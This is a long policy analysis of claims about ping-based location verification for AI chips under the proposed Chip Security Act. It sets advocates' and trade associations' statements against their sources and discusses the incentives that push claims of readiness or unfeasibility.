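Applying the audit to Moolenaar's May 2025 statement leads back to Brass and Aarne's paper and CNAS's January 2024 report, then to older research on locating ordinary computers. The link to Moolenaar is an inference, so the aide should ask his office what he relied on. The 2024 reports contain no test on an AI chip. The only public demonstration that could have come before his statement is the one on H100 chips that Transformer reported in 2025.

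By the end of September 2026 the evidence had grown but was still limited to Alpay and Alpay's measurements on three rented machines and a few demonstrations without published figures. An aide repeating the claim could accurately say that engineers had shown that the main parts of a location check work, but that nobody had published a test against someone trying to hide a chip.

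## What is lost when technical findings are shortened for policymakers?

An aide who traces a claim about location verification to its source may find a 37-page paper and have only a minute or two to explain it to a legislator, so the aide must leave out most of it. Shortening does harm when it removes the details that limit the claim: which opponent the method was designed to counter, how widely it has been tried, when it could be in use, how confident the researchers were, and what else has to be in place for it to work.

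### Losses that begin in the technical papers

Brass and Aarne's 37-page study for IAPS (2024) sorts opponents into three classes by how much they would spend on cheating and how much they fear discovery. The one-page executive summary omits these classes. It keeps the word "seems" and the phrase "in the near future", but readers learn only two things about opponents, that the method would be harder to fool than satellite positioning and that it would help to deter and catch smugglers.

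In a longer summary that starts on the next page, Brass and Aarne warn that moderately advanced opponents could manipulate the results, and admit that open questions remain. An aide who read one page would therefore brief a legislator differently from one who read six. Brass and Aarne don't mention in either summary that the stricter version of the check might fail to clear more than half of the nearby chips.

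Tables compress findings even further. In a table, Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of ping-based location verification as "High", which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced buyers linked to a state. But in the section on the method, they write that smugglers could evade it with fast private lines or by taking over landmark servers. They explain in an appendix that the ratings reflect their own judgment, not empirical testing. A slide that reproduced only the table would omit both qualifications.

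Shortening also removes the ranges around estimates. Supporters of the Chip Security Act often say that smugglers took an estimated 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024. Mulligan called a forthcoming CNAS estimate of roughly 100,000 very imprecise and gave a range from tens of thousands to one million. A legislator deciding how much to spend on enforcement would want to know that the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

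### The Action Fund's claims and their sources

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, has published three short texts supporting the Chip Security Act. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* (24 September 2025) consists mostly of headings and one-line points. *The Chip Security Act* (10 December 2025) is a longer reply to critics. The third text, published on 2 March 2026, is a two-paragraph endorsement.

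The table sorts the main technical statements in the first two. A statement counts as supported if the public sources back it as worded. If they back only a narrower version, the statement has left out the conditions that made it narrower.

| Statement | Verdict | What the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| The Act mandates no specific technology and allows on-site audits | Supported | The bill accepts several methods, including audits and inventories |
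| Ping-based checks use security features that advanced chips already have | Supported | Brass and Aarne expected existing security modules to be enough, with a firmware update |
| Nvidia "agrees it can implement" software-based location verification | Conditions lost | Nvidia said that a system for sending limited data, including location, was feasible to develop |
| Working prototypes "confirm feasibility" | Conditions lost | A demonstration on H100 chips worked, but its public accounts give no figures and mention no attempt to cheat |
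| Chips already send temperature and power data, so location reporting is viable | Conditions lost | A chip can report on itself when its owner wants it to |
| The method can find a chip to within about 50 miles | Conditions lost | Researchers have come close to this with ordinary computers and dense networks of servers |
| The method protects privacy without enabling government surveillance | Conditions lost | Timing reveals nothing about the chip's work, but Brass and Aarne left open what oversight would prevent misuse |
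| The method "can be deployed at scale" | Conditions lost | Estimates of servers and costs suggest so, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists scaling to millions of chips as an open question |
| The method is "secure and widely deployed" | Unsupported | Reuters reported in May 2025 that the technology was not in broad use, and researchers had described several attacks |
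| Location verification is "proven technology" | Unsupported | Its components work, but nobody had published a test of the whole system against a smuggler |

In the statement about Nvidia, a small change in wording matters because "feasible to develop" describes work that a company could do, while "can implement" sounds as though the company only has to decide to do it. Nvidia's remark was also about sending location data, which is easier than proving a location to someone who doubts it. In December the Center for AI Safety Action Fund restored the words "technically feasible to develop", but added that it would take Nvidia's word for it, as though the remark settled whether the method would catch smugglers.

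"Confirm feasibility" reasonably describes the H100 demonstration if the task is to time a signed reply from a chip whose owner is cooperating. Someone reading about a law against smuggling will probably assume a harder task. The Action Fund also wrote "prototypes", although the public accounts available in September 2025 described only one.

The two unsupported statements have some basis. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google tracked the chips in its own data centres, and network engineers have long estimated the positions of ordinary computers. In its December reply, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cited satellite positioning and measurements of network delay as part of this history. The network delay example is relevant, but satellite positioning is an odd choice, because Brass and Aarne cite researchers who faked satellite signals for about $200.

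In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called location verification "a proven technology that can deploy at scale". Nvidia had by then built location software and demonstrated it privately, which strengthened the case that engineers could build such a system. The method was still unproven, because Nvidia had published no error or distance figures, and the first published measurements from rented AI chips, by the engineers Alpay and Alpay, came three months later. Even they described their method as suitable for cooperative hosts and "not tamper-proof".

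The Action Fund kept some important qualifications. Its September text presents on-site audits as an option for data centres that are cut off from the internet, and its December reply adds inventories and certifications by US companies that keep secure control of their chips. With these options, the Act could work even if ping-based checks turned out disappointing. A legislator could read an accurate account of the technology and still vote for the bill, so its supporters did not need to use the word "proven".

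Trade associations had asked for the technology to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. In its December reply, the Action Fund also argued that nobody can validate a system globally without deploying it, which is right if the demand is taken literally. But tests could go well beyond one demonstration without being global. Without a new law, a chip company could test a few hundred chips in several countries and pay outside experts to try to fool the check.

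### The Heritage Foundation's commentary

Dorsey (2026) argued for the Act in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a newspaper commentary of 26 May. She was then a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Several of her technical statements are accurate. Recent chips can prove their identity, engineers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s, and such checks are harder to fool than satellite positioning.

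Dorsey leaves out the conditions on two other findings. She calls the technical methods "already feasible" without specifying against which opponent or at what scale. She also writes that timing can achieve country-level precision, which is true only where a landmark server is near enough and the network is fast.

Dorsey's claim that attackers "can only add delays to signals and not reduce them" is wrong as a general statement. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so an attacker can reduce the delay by renting dark fibre, which is unused cable that would carry only the attacker's traffic. The signal still can't travel faster than light. Whether the shorter delay helps the attacker depends on how the check converts time into distance.

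Suppose a chip is in Kaliningrad, Russia, but its owner claims it is about 100 km away in Gdańsk, Poland, where there is a landmark server. Over a private line, the chip's reply to the server might take 1.2 milliseconds. Light travels through fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip could be up to 200 × 1.2 / 2 = 120 km from the server. A circle of that radius includes Kaliningrad, so the check doesn't clear the chip. Now suppose officials have narrowed their circles by measuring normal traffic, in which replies taking 1.2 milliseconds usually come from within 60 km. The check would then place the chip near Gdańsk and clear it.

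Dorsey is therefore right about the strict version of the check but wrong about the calibrated version, which the unsigned technical note on location verification recommends. Brass and Aarne estimated that a private line between the two cities would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. That would not deter a large smuggler, since one reported deal that Mulligan mentions sent 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia.

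Attackers also have methods that don't depend on line speed. Brass and Aarne cite research in which controlling a third of the landmark servers shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. Alpay and Alpay describe a relay attack, in which a smuggled chip's host forwards the challenge to a helper machine near the server and returns the helper's quick reply. A secret key should defeat this attack unless someone has copied it to the helper.

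Dorsey also writes that Nvidia already offers an opt-in location monitoring service and that only a requirement to use it is missing. But if Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia released that month, works as documented, a law requiring customers to use it would only produce their own reports of where their chips were.

Like the Action Fund, Dorsey reports that the bill accepts physical checks, and she acknowledges that "perfect security may be impossible". Other supporters mention limits even in very short texts, so a lack of space can't fully explain why some texts leave them out. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton concedes in a letter that "no tool is foolproof", and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that backs the Act, notes that chipmakers could choose any technologically feasible method.

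### How often do summaries exaggerate?

A handful of advocacy texts is too small a sample to show how common this is. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared many short texts with the papers they are based on.

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal papers they announced and the 668 news stories that followed. The study counted a press release as exaggerated if its claims went further than the paper's, whether or not they were true. By that standard, 40 per cent contained more direct advice to readers than the paper did, and 33 per cent contained stronger claims about cause and effect. Of the press releases about animal research, 36 per cent contained stronger conclusions about humans.

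News stories mostly followed the press release. When a press release exaggerated the advice, 58 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 17 per cent when it did not. For exaggerated claims about cause and effect, the figures were 81 and 18 per cent, and for exaggerated conclusions about humans, 86 and 10 per cent. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Everyone who writes about certain findings may be tempted to exaggerate them. But the results suggest that much of the distortion enters before a journalist starts work, in a text that the researchers' university issued and the researchers could usually have corrected.

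Aides can now ask a language model to summarise a paper. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models and compared 4,900 of their summaries with the original texts. They looked for three changes: a finding about the people in a study becoming a statement about people in general, a past-tense result becoming a present-tense fact, and a description becoming a recommendation. For example, the first two changes would turn "the chip answered in our test" into "chips can be located", and the third would produce "regulators should require location checks".

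Some of the models, including DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Summaries were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it simply asked for a summary. The newer models in the study also tended to do worse than the older ones.

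Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the percentages may be badly out of date for the tools an aide would use in late 2026. The three changes are still a useful checklist for any summary, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Do caveats make advice useless?

Advocates can reasonably object that caveats have drawbacks. Legislators have to vote yes or no, often after hearing from an opponent who expresses no doubts. A list of open questions can also become an excuse for doing nothing, and the Action Fund accuses the chip industry of using calls for further study that way. If admitting uncertainty also made people distrust advisers, careful advisers would lose arguments they deserved to win.

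Experiments suggest that stating uncertainty usually reduces trust only slightly, and that the effect depends on the wording. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from vague wording, such as a remark that the true number could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

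In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about whether eye protection reduced infection. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less and thought eye protection less effective. People told nothing about its quality responded much like those told it was high quality. When a summary leaves out the quality of its evidence, readers may therefore assume that the quality is high.

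*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr et al., 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. British readers trusted the balanced message as much as the persuasive one on COVID-19 vaccines, and more on nuclear power. But those who read the persuasive message about nuclear power were more likely to support nuclear power. Caveats can therefore reduce support for a proposal without reducing trust in the message, which gives advocates a reason to leave them out.

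All three studies tested members of the public, and none involved an unfinished technology. Legislators and their aides may react differently, since they expect advocacy and can ask questions. The experiments also don't measure what happens when a promised mechanism fails, which would probably damage an adviser's reputation more than stating a range would. Still, they give little reason to think that stating a specific limit would make advice on chips useless. A legislator who reads that nobody has published a test against smugglers knows what to ask for next. A general caveat such as "no tool is foolproof" is better than silence, but it gives less guidance because it applies to any tool.

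### One sentence with its conditions restored

The Action Fund's March 2026 endorsement contains a 29-word sentence stating that the Act closes the smuggling gap by requiring "a proven technology that can deploy at scale". The sentence adds that this needs no kill switches, backdoors or changes to hardware. A version of the same length could have read:

> The Act would require location checks. These might use software that has been demonstrated on H100s but has not been publicly tested at scale or against smugglers. The software probably needs another six months to four years of work.

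"Possibly" is there because the bill allows a choice of methods, including audits. "Demonstrated on H100s" keeps the best evidence then available, and the next words add the missing details about scale and the opponent. The dates combine two published estimates. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gave two to four years for a system that could support a treaty. "Probably" is there because neither estimate came from building such a system.

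The new sentence has no room for the assurance about kill switches and backdoors, which is accurate and would reassure foreign customers. That assurance could have its own sentence, since it describes what the bill requires and doesn't depend on how well the technology works.

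## Why might researchers and advocates present a mechanism as ready?

The Action Fund's staff may have called location verification proven simply because they believed it was. But people who want a mechanism written into law also have reasons to describe it favorably, and each reason would distort a different part of a readiness claim. These reasons don't prove that anyone exaggerated, since a researcher who needs a grant can still report every result accurately. Knowing about them only helps a reader decide what to check first.

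### Short legislative openings

Most bills in Congress never become law, so sponsors try to attach them to legislation that Congress passes every year, such as the defence bill that may include the Chip Security Act. If that fails, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

Advocates plan around such dates. On 25 March, the day before the House Foreign Affairs Committee met, FDD Action (2026) urged the committee's members to vote for the Act. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, says part of its approach is to "identify and capitalize on actionable policy windows".

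A short opportunity to influence policy mainly affects the date by which advocates say a mechanism will be ready. Legislators may put a mechanism aside if they hear it needs three more years, so an advocate is tempted to give the six months needed for the first firmware update instead of the years needed for wide use. This incentive clearly exists in AI policy, but it's hard to show that it changed anyone's timetable. CNAS called location checks "implementable immediately" in December 2024, five months before the Chip Security Act existed, so the Act's calendar can't explain that wording. However, a new administration was about to take office, which gave think tanks another reason to offer quick proposals.

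### Funders who reward influence

Much of the research on hardware-enabled mechanisms depends on a few philanthropic funders. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, offered between $2 million and $10 million. Longview gave priority to mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, and preferred firmware updates and add-on parts over new chip designs. Applicants also had to explain how their work would influence adoption by industry. The priority on short timelines would have given applicants with slower designs a reason to understate how long they needed.

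Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, looks for research with implications for policy. Its *Request for proposals* on AI governance gives *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report from January 2024, as an example of work it could fund. The need to renew grants may add to the pressure to influence policy. At its regular check-ins, Longview Philanthropy asks whether a grant has made the world better and whether to consider renewing it. A researcher can more easily show that a grant did good by pointing to a bill that cites the work than by reporting that a prototype failed.

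But both funders also reward caution. Longview offered money to people who would try to break the mechanisms, and said that states willing to cheat openly probably couldn't be stopped from tampering with them. It also listed problems with an early prototype for checking a chip's location. The prototype relied on the server's ordinary processor, which a smuggler would control, and somebody still had to assess whether an attacker could extract the chip's key. Open Philanthropy invites researchers to argue that a policy would be "unfeasible or unwise", so applicants could win a grant by finding faults.

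Funding can also bias a field without anyone exaggerating, because funders choose whom to support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a round of grants intended "to demonstrate the feasibility" of FlexHEG, the design with a guarantee processor in a sealed box. Four advisers recommended the grants through a process that generally favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that all of them like. This is a sensible way to find unusual ideas, but it also favours projects that one adviser may have overestimated. In this round, no adviser publicly objected to any of the grants.

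The organisations' own disclosures show where some of the money went:

| Source of money | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | IAPS | $2,916,898 in January 2024 and $828,049 that April | Salaries and running costs |
| Open Philanthropy | Rethink Priorities | $154,801 | AI governance research with a focus on hardware security features |
| Jaan Tallinn ($2.7 million), Future of Life Institute ($1 million), Blake Borgeson ($0.4 million) | Companies, universities and non-profits working on FlexHEG | $4.1 million | Showing that FlexHEG is feasible and making it more mature |

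Open Philanthropy disclosed the two grants to IAPS in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support* and a later notice. It separately disclosed the grant to Rethink Priorities, the non-profit that houses IAPS. It also supports a project at another think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, on enforcing chip export controls, and IST acknowledged this support when it launched the project.

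IAPS published Brass and Aarne's paper on location verification in May 2024, soon after both grants. The grants covered the institute's general costs, so they didn't depend on what the paper concluded. IAPS says it refuses money from for-profit organisations and any funding it believes might compromise its independence. That rules out payment from a company that sells tracking software, but a philanthropic funder may also hope that a mechanism will work. The Future of Life Institute, for example, helped pay for FlexHEG's development and has employed James Petrie, who co-wrote a report proposing it.

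### What academics say about grant applications

The most direct evidence that funding changes what researchers write comes from universities. For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), Jenn Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics at two research-intensive universities, one in Britain and one in Australia. Public funders in both countries asked applicants to predict how society would benefit from their research. The interviewees included both academics who had written these predictions and academics who had reviewed them.

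In The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research*, Chubb and Watermeyer report that interviewees commonly thought exaggeration was almost unavoidable when the benefit of research wasn't obvious. Some called the predictions of impact "charades" and "made up stories". A British professor said of one such claim, "Would I believe it? No", but added that it would help to get the money. An Australian lecturer defended the practice as imagination, not lying.

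Others involved disagreed about how serious the problem was. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could recognise implausible claims. He had an interest in defending the system he had run, but he had also seen far more applications than the interviewers. The interviewees disagreed about whether the predictions affected who got funded. Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) also note in *Impact sensationalism* that some headlines about their study exaggerated its findings.

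The interviews show that some academics knowingly exaggerate for money, but not how often, because Chubb and Watermeyer didn't compare the predictions with what happened later. Greenberg found distortions in most of the grant proposals he checked, which is firmer evidence of how common exaggeration is, but those proposals all concerned a single disease. Editors have also complained of exaggeration in published papers. According to Social Science Space's *Hype Terms In Research* (2023), the editor of *Cell Biology International* objected in 2014 to a growing number of "drama words".

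These findings apply only partly to research on AI chips. The pressure to invent benefits was strongest in subjects such as theoretical physics and literary theory, whereas a location check has an obvious use. A chip researcher is more likely to be tempted to exaggerate how well the method works or how soon it could be ready, and the interviews didn't cover claims of that kind. The readers also differ, since specialists review grant applications, while a legislator who receives a policy brief often can't tell whether its timetable is plausible. But a policy brief is usually public, so rival experts can correct it.

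### Officials' attention and opponents' attacks

Before a House committee voted on a related bill, the AI Overwatch Act, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republican members a fact sheet answering arguments against it. Others were competing for the same members' attention. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* quotes one representative complaining that influencers and corporate lobbyists had spread "lies and half-truths" about the bill.

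Such competition favours claims that a busy official can repeat. "The technology exists" is easier to remember than "the technology exists for networked chips whose owners cooperate", so claims are likely to leave out what the mechanism must do and whom it must work against. This could plausibly explain some of the omissions in the Action Fund's texts, though people also leave out details they don't know or think unimportant.

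Advocates may also be tempted to hide doubts they know about because they fear how opponents will use them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that there is "no guarantee" that the required mechanism would achieve what Congress wants. The heading above that passage calls location verification "Unreliable, Ineffective at Scale", which turns a lack of proof into a claim that the method fails. An advocate who has seen this happen might reasonably hesitate to publish a list of open questions.

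The Action Fund replied to critics in a myths-and-facts format, which suits false claims, such as the claim that the Act requires a kill switch. The format works badly for criticisms that are partly right, because the reply has to reject the whole criticism. A critic who says nobody has shown that location checks work against smugglers has identified a real gap, even if the checks would still be worth having.

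### Organisations that research and lobby

Some organisations explain a technology to legislators and also try to get a particular bill passed. The American Security Fund is a type of non-profit that US tax law allows to lobby much more freely than a charity. Its outside lobbyist, Allegiance Strategies (2025, 2026), reported $30,000 in income from the Fund for the third quarter of 2025 and the same amount for the second quarter of 2026. Both reports list the Chip Security Act alongside about twenty other bills, so neither shows how much of the money went towards the Act.

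An organisation in this position starts from the conclusion that Congress should pass the bill, then looks for evidence to support it. Tests that went badly help its case less than tests that went well. Combining research and advocacy can also improve the research, because people who work on a bill know which questions legislators need answered. A group that openly supports a bill also alerts readers to its possible bias. The problem is greater when a campaign document looks like a neutral technical report, because readers may be less sceptical.

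### Companies that would sell the checks

Advocates may have a commercial interest in presenting a mechanism as ready, because a law could directly create customers for their product. In February 2026, the American Security Fund and GeoComply jointly published *The Chip Security Act*, a paper urging Congress to pass the bill of the same name. GeoComply sells software that checks where people are when they use online services such as betting, and it also offers ping-based location checks for AI chips. Its sales page for those checks, *Location verification for export controls*, has a "Book a Demo" button and promotes the joint paper, which readers can get by filling in a GeoComply contact form.

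The paper's subtitle refers to "existing location verification technology", and the paper concludes that such technology "can effectively track the chips". The paper gives no error figures and describes no trial on AI chips. Its eleven footnotes cite smuggling cases, government announcements, financial sanctions rules and the bill, but no technical study of location checks. It calls the chip's secret key "unextractable", although hardware researchers disagree about how well current chips protect their keys. The American Security Fund and GeoComply, like Dorsey, say that a chip can't appear closer to a server than it is, which is true only of the strict version of the check.

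They admit that network delays can distort the results, but answer that "a well-designed system" will be more accurate and detect complex attempts to cheat. That describes what a good product should do without establishing whether anyone has built one.

GeoComply's experience is still relevant because its software runs on more than 200 million devices, and the company has dealt with some gamblers who try to disguise their location. This is better evidence of how location tracking works against opponents than Google's tracking of chips in its own data centres. But a phone can use satellite signals to find its location, whereas the paper says that AI chips need a different approach. A chip smuggler also has far more money at stake than most gamblers and physically controls the server.

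The paper discloses GeoComply's involvement. Its closing note describes the company as a specialist in location and device analytics, but doesn't mention that it markets a service for tracking chips. A legislator would want to know this, because the American Security Fund and GeoComply predict that location verification would "likely be the primary monitoring technique" under the Act.

Other vendors publicly supported the bill in June 2026. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records an endorsement by six companies that track technology. "US industry" overstates the support, since these six companies might gain customers from the bill and the main chip industry association opposed it. Their endorsement shows that they expect to benefit from the policy, believe in it, or both. They may also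 know more about the technology than most of its critics, but legislators can't learn much from that knowledge until the companies publish test results.

Chipmakers have a commercial interest in such mechanisms seeming unready, because distrust among overseas customers could threaten Nvidia's market share, as Transformer observes. Philanthropically funded projects can also involve commercial interests. Three companies, Earendil, Amodo Design and TamperSec, were due to receive about $3 million of the $4.1 million for FlexHEG. Developing hardware usually requires companies, but these three have a stake in the design's success that a university laboratory may not have.

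### Incentives to be accurate

Researchers who exaggerate also risk their reputations. Open Philanthropy considers an applicant's track record and openness about reasoning, and Longview compares each grant's results with expectations. A researcher who wants another grant or invitation to testify has a reason to avoid promises that will soon prove unrealistic.

This protection is weaker for long forecasts. Open Philanthropy typically prefers to start with a grant of one or two years, while the longer estimates for putting secure AI chips into wide use are about eight years. A funder would have to decide on renewal long before anyone could tell whether such a forecast was right. Claims about the present are easier to check, because if somebody calls a technology "proven", a reader can immediately ask for the test.

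Some researchers have published serious doubts about mechanisms they support. Brass and Aarne listed open questions about location checks and warned that determined states could defeat them. In October 2026, while Congress was considering the Act, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology released a report that favoured ping-based checks but gave them a mixed review. The researchers had simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. Yet one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips* that ping-based checks had "serious limitations" and that nobody could know how much smuggling they would deter.

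The simulations compare costs under assumed conditions, so they can't replace a test against smugglers. But the report is useful evidence about incentives, because its researchers described the method's weaknesses even though they worked for a policy institute, wrote for officials and published when there was an opportunity to legislate. The pressures on researchers may be real but too weak to determine what they write.

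Advocates can also argue that waiting for certainty favours whoever benefits from the present arrangements. In a letter released in March 2026, two of the Act's lead sponsors asked the Commerce Secretary to start implementing some of its provisions before Congress had passed it (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). Smuggling continues while engineers run tests. One estimate cited by Tavenner is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, or about 225,000 a year. If smuggling continued at that rate and a rough location check could stop one chip in twenty, another year of testing would let through about 11,000 chips that the check would have stopped.

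The smuggling estimate is very uncertain and the one-in-twenty figure is invented, but the reasoning is sound. A cheap check can be worth introducing before anyone knows exactly how well it works, as long as its failures would do little harm.

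## How much weight should industry claims of infeasibility carry?

Chip companies know more than anyone about what their products can do, so legislators have good reason to listen when these companies call a mechanism unworkable. But these companies would also have to pay for the mechanism and might lose customers over it. In opposing the Chip Security Act, they and their trade associations have combined accurate statements about missing tests with predictions too vague to check.

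### The trade associations' letter

On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Act. They asked the committee to consider other approaches before voting, starting with more resources for enforcement agencies, and to treat technical requirements as "a tool of last resort".

The two-page letter has two footnotes, neither about location technology. One cites an official's testimony on enforcement, and the other cites news reports about Chinese companies that used foreign cloud services or flew hard drives abroad. The lack of sources on the technology is a minor weakness in the associations' claim that a test hasn't happened, because anyone who knows of a test can cite it, but it is a more serious weakness in their predictions of costs and harms.

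| Claim in the letter | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Nobody has validated the technology at a global scale | Supported: published distances cover three rented machines |
| Nobody has tested it against adversaries | Supported: no public account describes such a test |
| Demonstrations in controlled settings don't reflect large-scale use | Supported: the H100 demonstration came with no figures and no attempt to cheat |
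| The bill assumes every data centre has a reliable connection | True of pings; later drafts also accept inspections and ownership attestations |
| Chinese users can get computing power remotely | Supported, but a location check isn't meant to prevent this |
| The mechanisms could add security flaws and reduce performance | Possible, depending on the design |
| The bill would impose steep costs | The associations gave no figure |

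The objection about isolated data centres is now much weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) describes the bill as accepting facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals, so a site without internet access can comply. But unaudited attestations catch very few violations, so the drafters made the bill easier to obey partly by accepting weaker evidence.

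The associations were also right that location checks do not catch remote access. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand without moving them (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Two weeks earlier, the administration had addressed remote access through a separate rule against renting China large quantities of chips it is not allowed to buy. The remote-access gap limits what location checks can do, but it does not show that they are infeasible.

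### Would location checks make chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy makes the security argument in more detail than the associations did. It points out that American and allied organisations would use the same chips as foreign buyers. An attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in sensitive government or military systems, or even shut those systems down.

The first danger is real, because any firmware that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe. How serious it is depends on what the firmware can do. A ping-based check only requires the chip to send a signed reply, so the firmware doesn't need to accept commands that change or stop the chip.

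The danger of a shutdown depends on a feature that the Act doesn't require. The Senate bill would have the Commerce and Defense departments study the feasibility of "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The Center concludes from this that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. That treats a study as a requirement, much as supporters of the Act treated the White House's instruction to "explore" location checks as a reason to implement them. CSIS reports that the draft bill avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches and requires the Commerce Secretary to ensure that mechanisms introduce no exploitable vulnerabilities. That requirement gives officials grounds to reject a risky design, though it can't guarantee flawless firmware.

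The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while leaving the government a way to listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Center wrongly describes his finding as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. The example is therefore better evidence that people can defeat a mandated control on a device they own than that outsiders will break in through it. Smugglers trying to defeat a location check would also have possession of the device.

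The Center also warns that chips would need extra components and more power. This may be true of some hardware designs, but the ping-based method relies mainly on security features that recent chips already have.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in a statement by its president, John Neuffer. The full text, in DQI's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*, rejects mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". News reports often left out the words "on-chip mechanisms", which limit the claim. The bill already accepted on-site audits, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had noted, so Neuffer was objecting to only some of the ways to comply.

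"New" is accurate, since no government was using remote location checks to enforce export controls. "Untested" is accurate only if it means untested at scale or against smugglers, because engineers had demonstrated timing checks on H100 chips and Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own software.

The claim "potentially infeasible" is harder to assess because SIA represents many companies. A check that is easy for Nvidia, whose recent chips contain a secret key, might be difficult for a company whose chips don't. Neuffer didn't specify which products or companies he had in mind, and he called the features "costly" without estimating the cost.

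At least one news report has left out his qualifier. In November 2026, Raphael Kahan reported in a brief for the Israeli news site ynet that SIA had called the bill's requirements "not feasible". Doubts about a mechanism can become overstated when repeated, just as claims of readiness do.

### Nvidia's own statements

Nvidia has been less negative about the technology than its trade association. In 2025 the company called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund later quoted that statement against the associations.

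When Nvidia denied that summer that its chips had backdoors, it also argued that backdoors and kill switches were bad ideas. Transformer noted that timing-based checks need neither. Foreign buyers might still avoid a chip that reports to US officials, however secure it is. That is a legitimate reason to oppose the bill, but it has no bearing on whether engineers can build the check.

In October 2026 *MIT Technology Review* asked Nvidia whether its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, could be used to prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny, Nvidia didn't answer directly. It replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" beside China's own computing power. The reply addressed whether such a tool was needed, not whether Fleet Intelligence could serve as one.

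Within weeks, Nvidia was promoting the same software as a remedy for smuggling. US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and returned after reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. Under the heading "Technology to Combat Smuggling and Diversion", it called the software a secure tool for verifying the identity and location of products.

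Three days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added that some customers or countries might not accept it.

Nvidia's new position needs as much scrutiny as its old one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no start date, no list of chips and no penalty for operators who refuse. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays to assess location, whereas Nvidia's earlier documentation described only a location label that customers supply. If Nvidia has added a timing check, it has not said how accurate the check is.

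According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. The trade associations had warned about the difficulty of tracking "tens of millions of chips and AI servers", and 100,000 is at most 1 per cent of that. By one estimate, smugglers took more than 400,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia cited no case in which the software had caught a smuggler.

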